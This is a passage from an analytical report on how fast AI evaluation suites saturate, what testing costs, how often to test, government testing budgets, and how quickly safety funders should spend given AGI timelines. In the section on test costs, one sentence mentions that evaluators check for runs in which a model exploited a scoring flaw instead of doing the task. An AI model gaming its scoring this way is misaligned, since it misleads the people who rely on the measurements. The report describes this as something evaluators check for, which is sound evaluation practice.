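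METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end was no higher than the estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. On 8 May METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

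These dates offer a check on the formula for a suite's life. METR first published a time horizon for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and on the new suite that horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes. A limit of 16 hours is three times as long, or 1.6 doublings. Models would reach it on about 9 May 2026 if the horizon doubled every 89 days, and in mid-July if it doubled every 131 days. The warning appeared one day before the earlier date. The match is partly luck, since nobody had named 16 hours as the limit in December and the suite was imprecise well before May. Still, a planner who used the recent 89-day trend would have predicted the date much better than one who used the longer 131-day trend.

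Even people close to the work expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and METR has only guessed how long people would need for many of them.

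METR had said in January that it was prioritizing harder evaluations. The next results came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. So the replacement took nearly ten months at least, and for more than six of them METR's public suite could not reliably measure the best models. METR had other evidence in the meantime, including what it saw inside Anthropic. A regulator with a single suite and no access to a developer would have had much less evidence.

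Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and fell short of people on them. A suite of programming tasks can therefore become too easy while a suite that tests judgement still has years of use left, so a single doubling time won't fit both.

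The doubling time may also vary with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through that easier range in 2023 and 2024, which would have made the trend look faster than it should be for longer tasks. There is little sign so far of the slowdown this implies, but the measurements that could show it are the least precise.

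### What tests cost

Running an existing evaluation suite is fairly quick. METR gives each model six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this takes a day, but it typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need fixing. Staff also have to look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR skips some models for lack of capacity. In May it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured.

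Timing people on the tasks is slower. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the same tasks as the models. Its original suite drew on more than 800 attempts, which took about 2,500 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the fees would come to $375,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks or checking the results.

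The bill grows with the models, because a task that is 16 times as long takes a person 16 times as long to attempt. Suppose that three people attempt each of a suite's 30 hardest tasks, again at $150 an hour:

| Length of hardest tasks | Working time per attempt | Fees for 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 2 days | $216,000 |
| 256 hours | More than 6 weeks | $3.5 million |
| 4,096 hours | About 2 years | $55 million |

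With a four-month doubling time, each row comes 16 months after the previous one. The last row is impossible both because of its cost and because the attempts would take longer than the suite's useful life.

In practice, evaluators cut back on timing people. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. This may matter little for measuring the growth trend but more for measuring the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

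If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR believes, the predicted date when a suite will expire does not change, because the models' level and the suite's ceiling both rise by a factor of 2.3 and the number of doublings between them stays the same. But if a company's threshold is a fixed number of hours, the same error moves the date when models reach it by 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at a four-month doubling time. A budget holder could reasonably save money on human timing for most of the scale and spend it on tasks close to a threshold. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

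Trials of how much AI helps people can become unreliable even if they haven't saturated, because people become unwilling to work without AI. In METR's trials, software developers could use AI only on a randomly chosen share of their tasks. By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable, partly because developers were refusing to take part or holding back work that they expected AI to speed up. Many were also running several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

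METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The design measures the difference between two models, not the total effect of AI, and the pilot covered only one task. It would suit the pathogen institute only if an older model was known to be safe, since otherwise the trial could show that two models help equally without showing how much either helps.

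Assessments inside a company mainly require staff time. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. A body that wanted to assess four developers twice a year on the same scale would need about four full-time staff for the assessments alone. The people who can do this work are often also needed to build the next evaluation suite.

AI could make evaluations cheaper to build, but it doesn't yet help with test design, where the delay is longest. As part of the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. If AI speeds up programming more than test design, evaluation suites will become outdated sooner, but the time needed to build new ones won't fall as much.

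### How often to test

Testing protects against a dangerous capability only if it is frequent enough. Suppose an institute tests a model every three months and gets results half a month later, and the developer then takes two and a half months to switch on a safeguard. If a model falls just short of the alert level in one test, six months can pass before the safeguard works. If capabilities double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in that time, so the institute has to set the alert level at about 35% of the dangerous level. The figure is 25% if the doubling time is three months and 50% if it is six.

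This margin is 2^(*D*/*d*), where *D* is the whole delay from one test to a working safeguard and *d* is the doubling time. Saving a week anywhere in *D* has the same effect, so halving the interval between tests from three months to six weeks helps far more than cutting a two-week evaluation to one week, though it doubles the number of tests.

Companies have scheduled tests both by growth in computing power and by calendar time. Anthropic's first policy called for a test at every fourfold rise in effective computing power and included a sixfold buffer, which the company later dropped. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective computing power grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold rise takes 7.6 months and a sixfold rise 9.8 months. If the pace doubled, both periods would halve.

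An interval based on computing power shortens automatically when a company scales up faster. But it relies on the assumption that a fourfold rise can't take a model from harmless to dangerous, and it can miss improvements that come from better tools after training. In October 2024 Anthropic added a second condition, under which six months' worth of such improvements also triggers testing. A calendar interval catches these improvements too, but the faster capabilities grow, the more they can improve between tests. In six months they improve 2.8-fold if they double every four months, and eightfold if they double every two. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. Their suggestions include benchmarks with new questions every month.

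The price of a test also matters. Let *c* be the cost of one round of tests, *q* the chance that the capability arrives in any given month, and *b* the harm from each month in which it exists undetected. Testing every *T* months costs *c*/*T* a month. A capability that arrives between tests goes unnoticed for *T*/2 months on average, which adds *q* × *b* × *T*/2. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*q* × *b*)).

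As a hypothetical example, if a round of testing costs $200,000, the monthly chance is 2% and each month without detection causes $5 million of harm, the institute should test every two months. If the monthly chance rises to 8%, it should test every month. A fourfold increase in risk justifies only twice as many tests because each additional round shortens the delay in detection by less than the one before.

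An existing testing schedule also implies a forecast. With the same costs, an institute that tests every six months is acting as if the capability had about a 0.2% chance of arriving in any month. If its published forecast is 2%, either the schedule is wrong or the institute thinks each month the capability goes undetected does much less harm than assumed.

### What public budgets assume

Governments usually budget an amount for each year without mentioning the pace of AI progress. An unusually clear example is the plan that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). It gave the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. According to a footnote, the money is to "maintain current operations".

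That is a cut of 9% in the first year, before inflation. The department's total research budget was to grow in real terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research projects, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million, and the department said it would look for chances to give it more.

The institute's own measurements were hard to reconcile with a flat budget. In December 2025 it reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length would double six times over the plan's four years, a 64-fold increase. At METR's rate of roughly four months for software tasks, it would double twelve times, an increase of more than 4,000-fold. If each evaluation suite covered a 16-fold range of task lengths, an institute would have to replace its suites once or twice at the slower rate and about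 three times at the faster one.

These figures don't show that the budget should have grown 64-fold, because many costs, such as buildings and managers, don't depend on how capable models are, and AI may take over more of the testing. But with the same staff and money, the institute could run as many tests in 2029 as in 2026 and still know less about the best models, because more of its tests would have saturated and it would have timed people on fewer of the long tasks. A flat budget is enough only if progress slows, tests become cheaper about as fast as they become harder, or the government accepts less certain results. DSIT didn't say in its plan which of these it expected.

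The flat budget lasted just under a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute, a 50% increase on the £240 million planned for the four years. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, mostly for detecting biological threats and developing treatments and vaccines against them, not for testing AI models.

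The increase addresses some of the criticism of the flat plan, but the plan can still delay new tests. If a suite takes nine months to build and specialists take a year to recruit, money announced in October 2026 may not produce new tests until 2028. An institute that had known in 2025 that the money was coming could have started hiring then. DSIT allowed itself to move money between years and programmes, but this helps more with delays and underspending than with a general shortage.

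There is less evidence from the United States and the European Union. Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year to set up the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The British institute had £66 million a year later, more than eight times as much. American budgets are annual, so Congress can respond to new forecasts every year, but a director can't be sure of funding for a suite of evaluations that takes longer than a year to build and use.

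The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024, and in 2025 it reported having more than 125. Far fewer of them can build a test, because the staff include lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office enforces rules and promotes AI as well as evaluating models. The EU budgets seven years at a time. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would double 21 times in that period, a two-million-fold increase, but the trend should not be trusted that far ahead. A seven-year evaluation budget can sensibly fix the cost of permanent staff, but not the number or price of the test suites they will need.

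Governments already budget for equipment that wears out. In DSIT's plan, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, gets £327 million in 2026/27, £456 million in 2027/28 and £337 million in 2028/29, because a payment for its new supercomputer is due in 2027/28. A testing body could have a similar budget line for replacing its test suites, separate from salaries. The replacement date would be less certain than one in a supercomputer contract, so the department would need to be able to bring the money forward when models approached the maximum score on the old suite.

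## Deciding how fast a funder should spend

A government department usually has to spend its budget within the year, but a foundation can invest its money and spend it later. Waiting makes the fund larger and gives the foundation time to learn which projects work. However, money meant to make a dangerous capability safer may do little good if it is still invested when the capability arrives. A foundation that saves most of its money is therefore relying on the capability arriving late.

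### A two-year example

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for safety research and two years to spend it. (All numbers here are invented.) The capability has a 20% chance of arriving at the end of the first year, and otherwise it arrives at the end of the second. Unspent money earns 10%.

If every dollar bought the same amount of research, the foundation should spend everything at once. A dollar saved would grow to $1.10 but have only an 80% chance of being useful, so it would be worth 88 cents. But a field can't make equally good use of unlimited money in one year, because the best projects take the first grants and later grants go to weaker ones. Suppose, then, that each year's research output rises with the square root of spending, so that doubling the money buys only 1.4 times as much research. To get the most research done before the capability arrives, on average, the ratio of first-year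 spending to savings should be

1/[(1 − *p*)² × (1 + *r*)],

where *p* is the chance that the capability arrives after one year and *r* is the investment return.

| Chance of arrival after one year | Investment return | Best first-year spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $59 million |
| 50% | 10% | $78 million |
| 20% | 50% | $51 million |
| 20% | 900% (money grows tenfold) | $14 million |

The time research takes can override this calculation. If projects need a year to produce results, anything the foundation spends in the second year comes too late, so it should spend the whole $100 million at the start.

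How fast a foundation should spend also depends on other funders. Suppose the foundation faces the odds and return in the first row, but other donors will spend another $100 million in the second year. The foundation should again spend everything in the first year, because its money does more good while the field is short of funds.

### Dickens's model

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) checks the intuition that funders should spend faster if AGI is near. In the model, all donors to AI safety act as one and choose once a decade, for two centuries, how much of their capital to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they fund enough research before AGI arrives, they can spend the remaining money on other good causes, and its value rises with the logarithm of the amount. If they don't, everyone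 dies and the money is worth nothing.

| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived |
| About 2050 | Rises to a peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

A rate of 5% looks low for a ten-year timeline, and it depends heavily on the value Dickens assigned to leftover money. In an earlier draft of the model, which only minimised the chance of extinction, the optimal share to spend each decade was much larger, and under some conditions it was everything. Shorter timelines call for faster spending in both versions, but the rate itself is much less certain.

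Dickens also assumed that donors can turn money into research instantly and at any scale. When a reader asked what would change if people were scarcer than money, Dickens answered that people can't save their labour for later but can spend it recruiting and training others, which works like an investment. With a median date of 2050, a workforce at 1% of the size needed and a 20% yearly return on recruiting, the model's best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050.

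That plan leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before anyone has started on the research. It scores best in the model because a workforce growing at 20% a year takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, and until then its small size makes success unlikely. A funder who thinks that early research is useful in itself, or that recruits learn by doing it, has good reason to reject the plan.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

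*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, in which a single funder tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can save money or spend it on research or influence. Research includes technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence means some control over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or policy.

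The funder's money *M* grows at a rate *r* and falls with spending on research, *x*ᵣ, and on influence, *x*ᵢ. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, the yearly changes in money, research *R* and influence *I* are:

- Money: *r* × *M* − *x*ᵣ − *x*ᵢ
- Research: *x*ᵣ^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*
- Influence: *c* × *x*ᵢ^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25 × *I*

The exponents on spending set how fast returns diminish. Doubling the research budget adds only 23% to the year's new research, and doubling the influence budget adds only 15% to the year's new influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, while half of any influence is gone in 2.8 years. Having some influence makes it easier to gain more, but competition makes influence more expensive. The factor *c* starts at 1 in 2015, drops to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when a given amount of spending buys a fiftieth of what it first did.

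Research and influence together determine preparedness, *S*. Research has the greater weight, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives at time *t*, the chance that it goes well is

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l* × (*S* − *S*₀))),

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how sharply the odds improve around that point. The curve is S-shaped, so extra preparation does little for a funder who is hopelessly unprepared or nearly certain to succeed, and most for one in between.

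The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the forecast probability of AGI arriving at time *t*. The last term discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might make the work irrelevant first.

Cook and Corlouer solved this for three median dates and three levels of difficulty. "Easy" means a 25% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, "medium" 10% and "hard" 4%. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the minimum improvement over spending 4% a year indefinitely.

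| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 6–8% (6% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. In most cases, the best schedule was 5 to 15% better than spending only the interest. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a 40% chance of success to 44%.

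Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at once and looked for spending schedules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year. The best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. Cook warned that these results came from few samples, but they suggest that 35% suits a funder who is confident that AGI is both near and hard to make safe, rather than funders in general.

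### A late warning

The model also allows for what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a moment shortly before AGI arrives when the funder learns the date and can spend quickly. The main results don't include a fire alarm. Adding one improved the outcome by 36% when the funder could spend 10% of its money in the final six months, and by 56% when it could spend 20% in the final year.

In the model, a warning made faster early spending optimal. This surprised Cook and Corlouer, and we might have expected the warning to favour saving, since the funder could wait for it. They speculated that a warning works like having more money at the start, which also speeds up spending.

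These figures need caution because a reader found that the value of spending after the warning depended on the unit of money. The model raises spending to a power of 0.3 for ordinary research and 0.05 for last-minute research. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, spending one million produces 1 in both cases. If it is measured in dollars, the same amount produces 63 in ordinary times and 2 after the warning. Cook replied that the main results are unaffected because they assume no late spending, and planned to give both periods the same exponent in a later version.

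### What drives the results

The S-shaped curve explains why difficulty has opposite effects in different columns of the table. If the problem is harder, a funder should spend faster with a 2030 median but more slowly with a 2040 or 2050 median. In the later cases, a funder on the flat lower part of the curve does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. For the same reason, a funder with ten times as much money should spend a much larger share of it each year.

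Cook and Corlouer assumed that funds for AI safety would at first grow by 20% a year and later by 8.5%. Slower growth made slower spending optimal, even though a low return on savings might seem a reason to spend sooner. This is presumably because a funder that expects to have less money later can't afford to spend as much now.

One reader, who had modelled the same choice as a game between funders, objected to the assumption of a single funder. Funders who control only part of the money have to consider how other donors will react, which can change how fast they should spend. Cook replied that people who fund work on catastrophic risks from AI mostly share a goal, so treating them as one funder was accurate enough. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is today, because more large funders have since entered the field, including one that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

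Another reader thought that raising spending so much would do harm, for example by giving donors a reputation for wasting money, and suspected that donors had already funded every project worth funding. The model can't represent either problem, because in it each extra dollar always does some good. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge a related weakness, that they kept diminishing returns constant over time, although funders in 2022 had too few people to vet projects and might be able to use more money once they had more.

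They think the model's biggest gap is that it leaves out research by outsiders. If universities and companies do most of the safety research anyway, how fast a funder spends hardly matters.

### What shorter forecasts change

All of these inputs date from October 2022. Cook and Corlouer started from about $4 billion for AI safety, or roughly 15% of an estimated $32 billion held by donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The collapse showed that a funder who counts on 20% growth can instead lose its savings before AGI arrives.

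The shortest forecast Cook and Corlouer considered in 2022 had a median of 2030, eight years away, and their spending rates for it were 25 to 35%. In early 2026 the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033, seven years away, so the most urgent column in their table now fits a fairly ordinary forecast. The AI Futures Project's median of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher is far shorter than anything in the table.

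Ignoring investment growth, a funder that spends 5% of its money a year has 90% left after two years. At 35% a year, it has 42% left after two years and 3% after eight. A funder that believes the shortest forecasts should spend faster than any rate in the table, unless it thinks its money would have much more effect if AGI comes late. Cook and Corlouer found that saving for a late arrival while expecting an early one was the best plan only in special cases, such as one where the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately was 0.1%.

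But the model's diminishing returns also limit how much a funder can achieve by spending heavily later. Spending ten times as much on research in one year produces only twice as much new research, so a funder that changes its forecast from 2035 to 2028 can't make up for the years in which it saved, however much money it has.

### The case for saving until AI can do the work

The philosopher Will MacAskill draws nearly the opposite conclusion from short timelines. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from July 2026, he argues that large donors should save most of their money until AI greatly speeds up research. By then, investments could plausibly have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI workers could replace specialists who are hard to hire today. On this view, money is most useful during the rapid progress that follows AGI, so donors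 need not spend it before AGI arrives.

A draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget by the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, proposes 30 to 50%. Over the three years and five months then left until that date, the donor would spend about 1.5% of its remaining money each year under MacAskill's figure and 10 to 18% under Carol N's.

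Carol N's best argument is that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the funding for a cause. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, and the $100 billion a year that other donors hold in AI shares also grows tenfold, the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of a trillion-dollar total. In the two-year example, a tenfold return justified spending only $14 million in the first year. But if other donors hold ten times as much as the foundation, earn the same return and spend it all in the second year, the foundation should spend its whole $100 million in the first.

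Carol N adds that new organisations need years to earn trust and work out what to do, so donations now create places to donate later. MacAskill partly agrees and favours spending now on whatever will help donors give more effectively later. He also worries that effective philanthropy may depend on slow real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up, which would undermine most of the case for waiting.

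Donors who wait can use the time to learn, though a commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that people become wiser mainly by trying things. The commenter had put money into an account that could pay only registered charities, and later decided that the best opportunities were elsewhere. That is a reason for savers to keep their money free of such restrictions, and perhaps a stronger reason to make some grants early.

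In a reply to Carol N, a reader quotes Mowshowitz calling MacAskill's position "bonkers" because by the time the savings have grown, humanity will either have lost or have all the funding it needs. Carol N attributes this disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives could vary enormously in quality, and that improving them therefore matters more than preventing extinction. That argument is weak for a funder concerned with a specific danger, such as AI helping people make pathogens, because the safeguard has to work when the capability arrives.

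*We need unhobbled donors* goes further than Carol N and questions whether more money will be useful at all in 2028 or 2029. It argues that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. That is probably right for a donor whose money is a small part of the total. But if the field's main funders spend everything by 2029 and AGI arrives in 2040, their grantees will have to close or find other donors.

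Funders who save also risk losing the money, because several of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One contributor reported Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another thought such a loss might not matter, because safety funding would be worth less if AI slowed down. That is true of emergency work but not of salaries, since funders would still have to pay researchers for the extra years the slowdown lasted.

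### What funders have done since 2025

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was "playing catch-up".

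In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger explained part of the delay. For several years he had accepted that rapid AI progress might continue while "on some level expecting" it to slow down. By March 2026 he had concluded that people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. Coefficient had already raised its technical safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might do more good by setting up organisations that could use large sums later.

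Spending did increase dramatically. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $168 million for its technical safety, security and field-building work in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also changed its process so that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and it approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

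Its first reason is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Its second is that it expects much more philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use that money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and said it depended on two share listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

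The second reason would justify some of the increase even under long timelines. In November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) gave the same reason to explain why Coefficient and Good Ventures were also speeding up their spending on global health. So the growth in AI grants doesn't measure how much forecasts alone changed the budget.

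Other funders are growing too, according to the estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

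With several smaller funders, the total rises from about $550 million to about $1.8 billion, though the bulletin counts some money twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it covers a wider set of grants.

This is hard to compare with Cook and Corlouer's rates because Coefficient's announcements don't say how much capital it has set aside for AI safety. Spending $1 billion a year would be 35% of a $2.9 billion fund but 5% of a $20 billion one.

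### Money, people or projects

In October 2025, Coefficient described the field as profoundly short of money. By the following spring, a recruitment post from its AI staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, described money sitting in an account for another year because nobody had time to investigate grants. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. That September, Coefficient still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

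Shorter timelines have made this shortage worse. Coefficient's staff now spend more time identifying gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes much more work per dollar than renewing a grant. They had to close an open call for proposals to free up time for this work.

A commenter doubted that money was idle for lack of staff, and named five established organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also pointed out that SFF hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. A Coefficient employee replied that some organisations want a wider range of donors, some are waiting for a review that nobody has time to do, and some could use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

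The last of these reasons concerns timing rather than staff. A funder should reject a useful project only if it expects the money to do more good elsewhere or later. A funder that now expects AGI several years sooner than it once did also expects to have less time to find something better, so it should usually accept projects it would previously have turned down. Coefficient says it still expects to refuse many good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. That may be right if staff time is scarce, but renewing a grant to a trusted organisation takes little staff time.

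Hiring grantmakers also takes time. At $30 million to $100 million in grants per grantmaker each year, Coefficient would need 10 to 33 more grantmakers to give away another $1 billion a year. If recruiting and training them takes a year, it has to decide in 2027 how much it wants to be able to spend in 2028, before it knows how much the new donors will give or whether AGI is any closer.

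## Dividing people and projects between early and late arrival dates

New grantmakers will also have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. A project that improves a company's security within a year helps if a dangerous capability arrives in 2028, whereas a programme that interests students in AI safety may not produce its first researchers until 2033. A common rule is to divide effort among the possible dates in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by its leverage, which is how much good a given amount of effort does if the capability arrives then.

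### Probability times leverage

A hypothetical research group of 26 people thinks a capability will arrive in 2028, 2033 or 2042. It judges that the same work would do three times as much good if the capability arrives in 2028 as in 2033, and a third as much if it arrives in 2042.

| Arrival date | Probability | Leverage | Product | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 15 |
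| 2033 | 45% | 1 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 2042 | 30% | 1/3 | 0.10 | 2 |

Most of the group should prepare for 2028, even though 2033 is the most likely date. The two dates would deserve equal effort only if leverage were 1.8 times as high for 2028 as for 2033 (45/25).

Splitting people in exact proportion is right if each doubling of effort does the same amount of good. If output rises with the square root of effort, as in the foundation's two-year example, the shares should be proportional to the squares of the products. That assigns 19 people to 2028, 7 to 2033 and none to 2042.

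In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns against planning only for the most likely date. He uses a forecast from early 2026 in which Daniel Kokotajlo gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. A planner who prepared only for the next term would ignore 65% of the probability. The current term would deserve more effort than the next if its leverage were just 1.25 times as high.

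The rule divides the effort of a whole field. An individual who split each week between three possible arrival dates would probably do all the work badly. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that people should specialise even if their forecasts are identical, and that employees of AI companies and officials in key posts should concentrate on very early dates, while high-school students should concentrate on later ones.

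### The case for early dates

If the capability arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will contribute more. About 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. The technical workforce was growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it will be 2.6 times as large in 2033 as in 2028. If each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good, an extra researcher will do 2.6 times as much good if the capability arrives in 2028 rather than 2033.

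These headcounts are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A reader inferred from past revisions that the technical headcount might need to rise by 50 to 100%. Such an increase would not change the comparison between 2028 and 2033, which uses only the growth rate.

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill reply in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that people who worry about AI will also have more money, staff and knowledge by the later date. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035.

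Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of a person's time. A researcher who works alone contributes less as the field grows, while one who recruits and trains others can contribute more and loses much less by aiming for a later date.

Near-term systems are also easier to foresee. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, condenses several arguments by Ryan Greenblatt. One is that if powerful AI comes soon, we probably know which companies and countries will build it, roughly how, and which politicians will be in charge. Ord agrees that a later world would be much harder to predict. In early 2017, nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had published the transformer design that today's language models depend on.

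If advanced AI arrives later, researchers should understand its risks better by then. Forethought points out that a later arrival allows 8 to 18 more years of research, and that some serious threats, such as coups carried out with AI, have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years. This is a good reason to train people who can use the better understanding when it comes, but not to study the AI systems of 2042 now, when researchers would have to guess what they will look like.

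The third argument is that work for late dates can wait. If progress is slow, there will be time to change plans, but a group that prepared for 2042 could not catch up if the capability arrived in 2028. Delaney and Forethought both answer that some work has to happen in sequence and nobody can rush it at the end. Ord's examples include founding a research field, finishing a PhD and rising through a large organisation. Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage lifelong giving, took 17 years to pass 10,000 members.

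Work that takes five years can wait until the end of 2037 if it is needed by the end of 2042, but has to start within two years if it is needed by the end of 2033. The slow work that most needs to start now is therefore mostly for the middle date, and the argument for waiting is strongest for the latest date.

The danger of early arrival can be a reason to focus on either early or late dates. Delaney notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should work on that scenario. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see early arrival as hopeless and prefer to work on later dates, when success is possible. This matches the S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model, in which effort does the most good when the odds are near even.

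Delaney finds the case for early dates slightly stronger and suggests planning for the 30th-percentile date, while calling this "very simplistic". In the invented example, the 30th percentile falls in 2033. If the chance of arrival in 2028 rose from 25% to 31%, the 30th percentile would shift to 2028, and a group that planned around a single date would have to move all 26 people.

### What a later arrival would be worth

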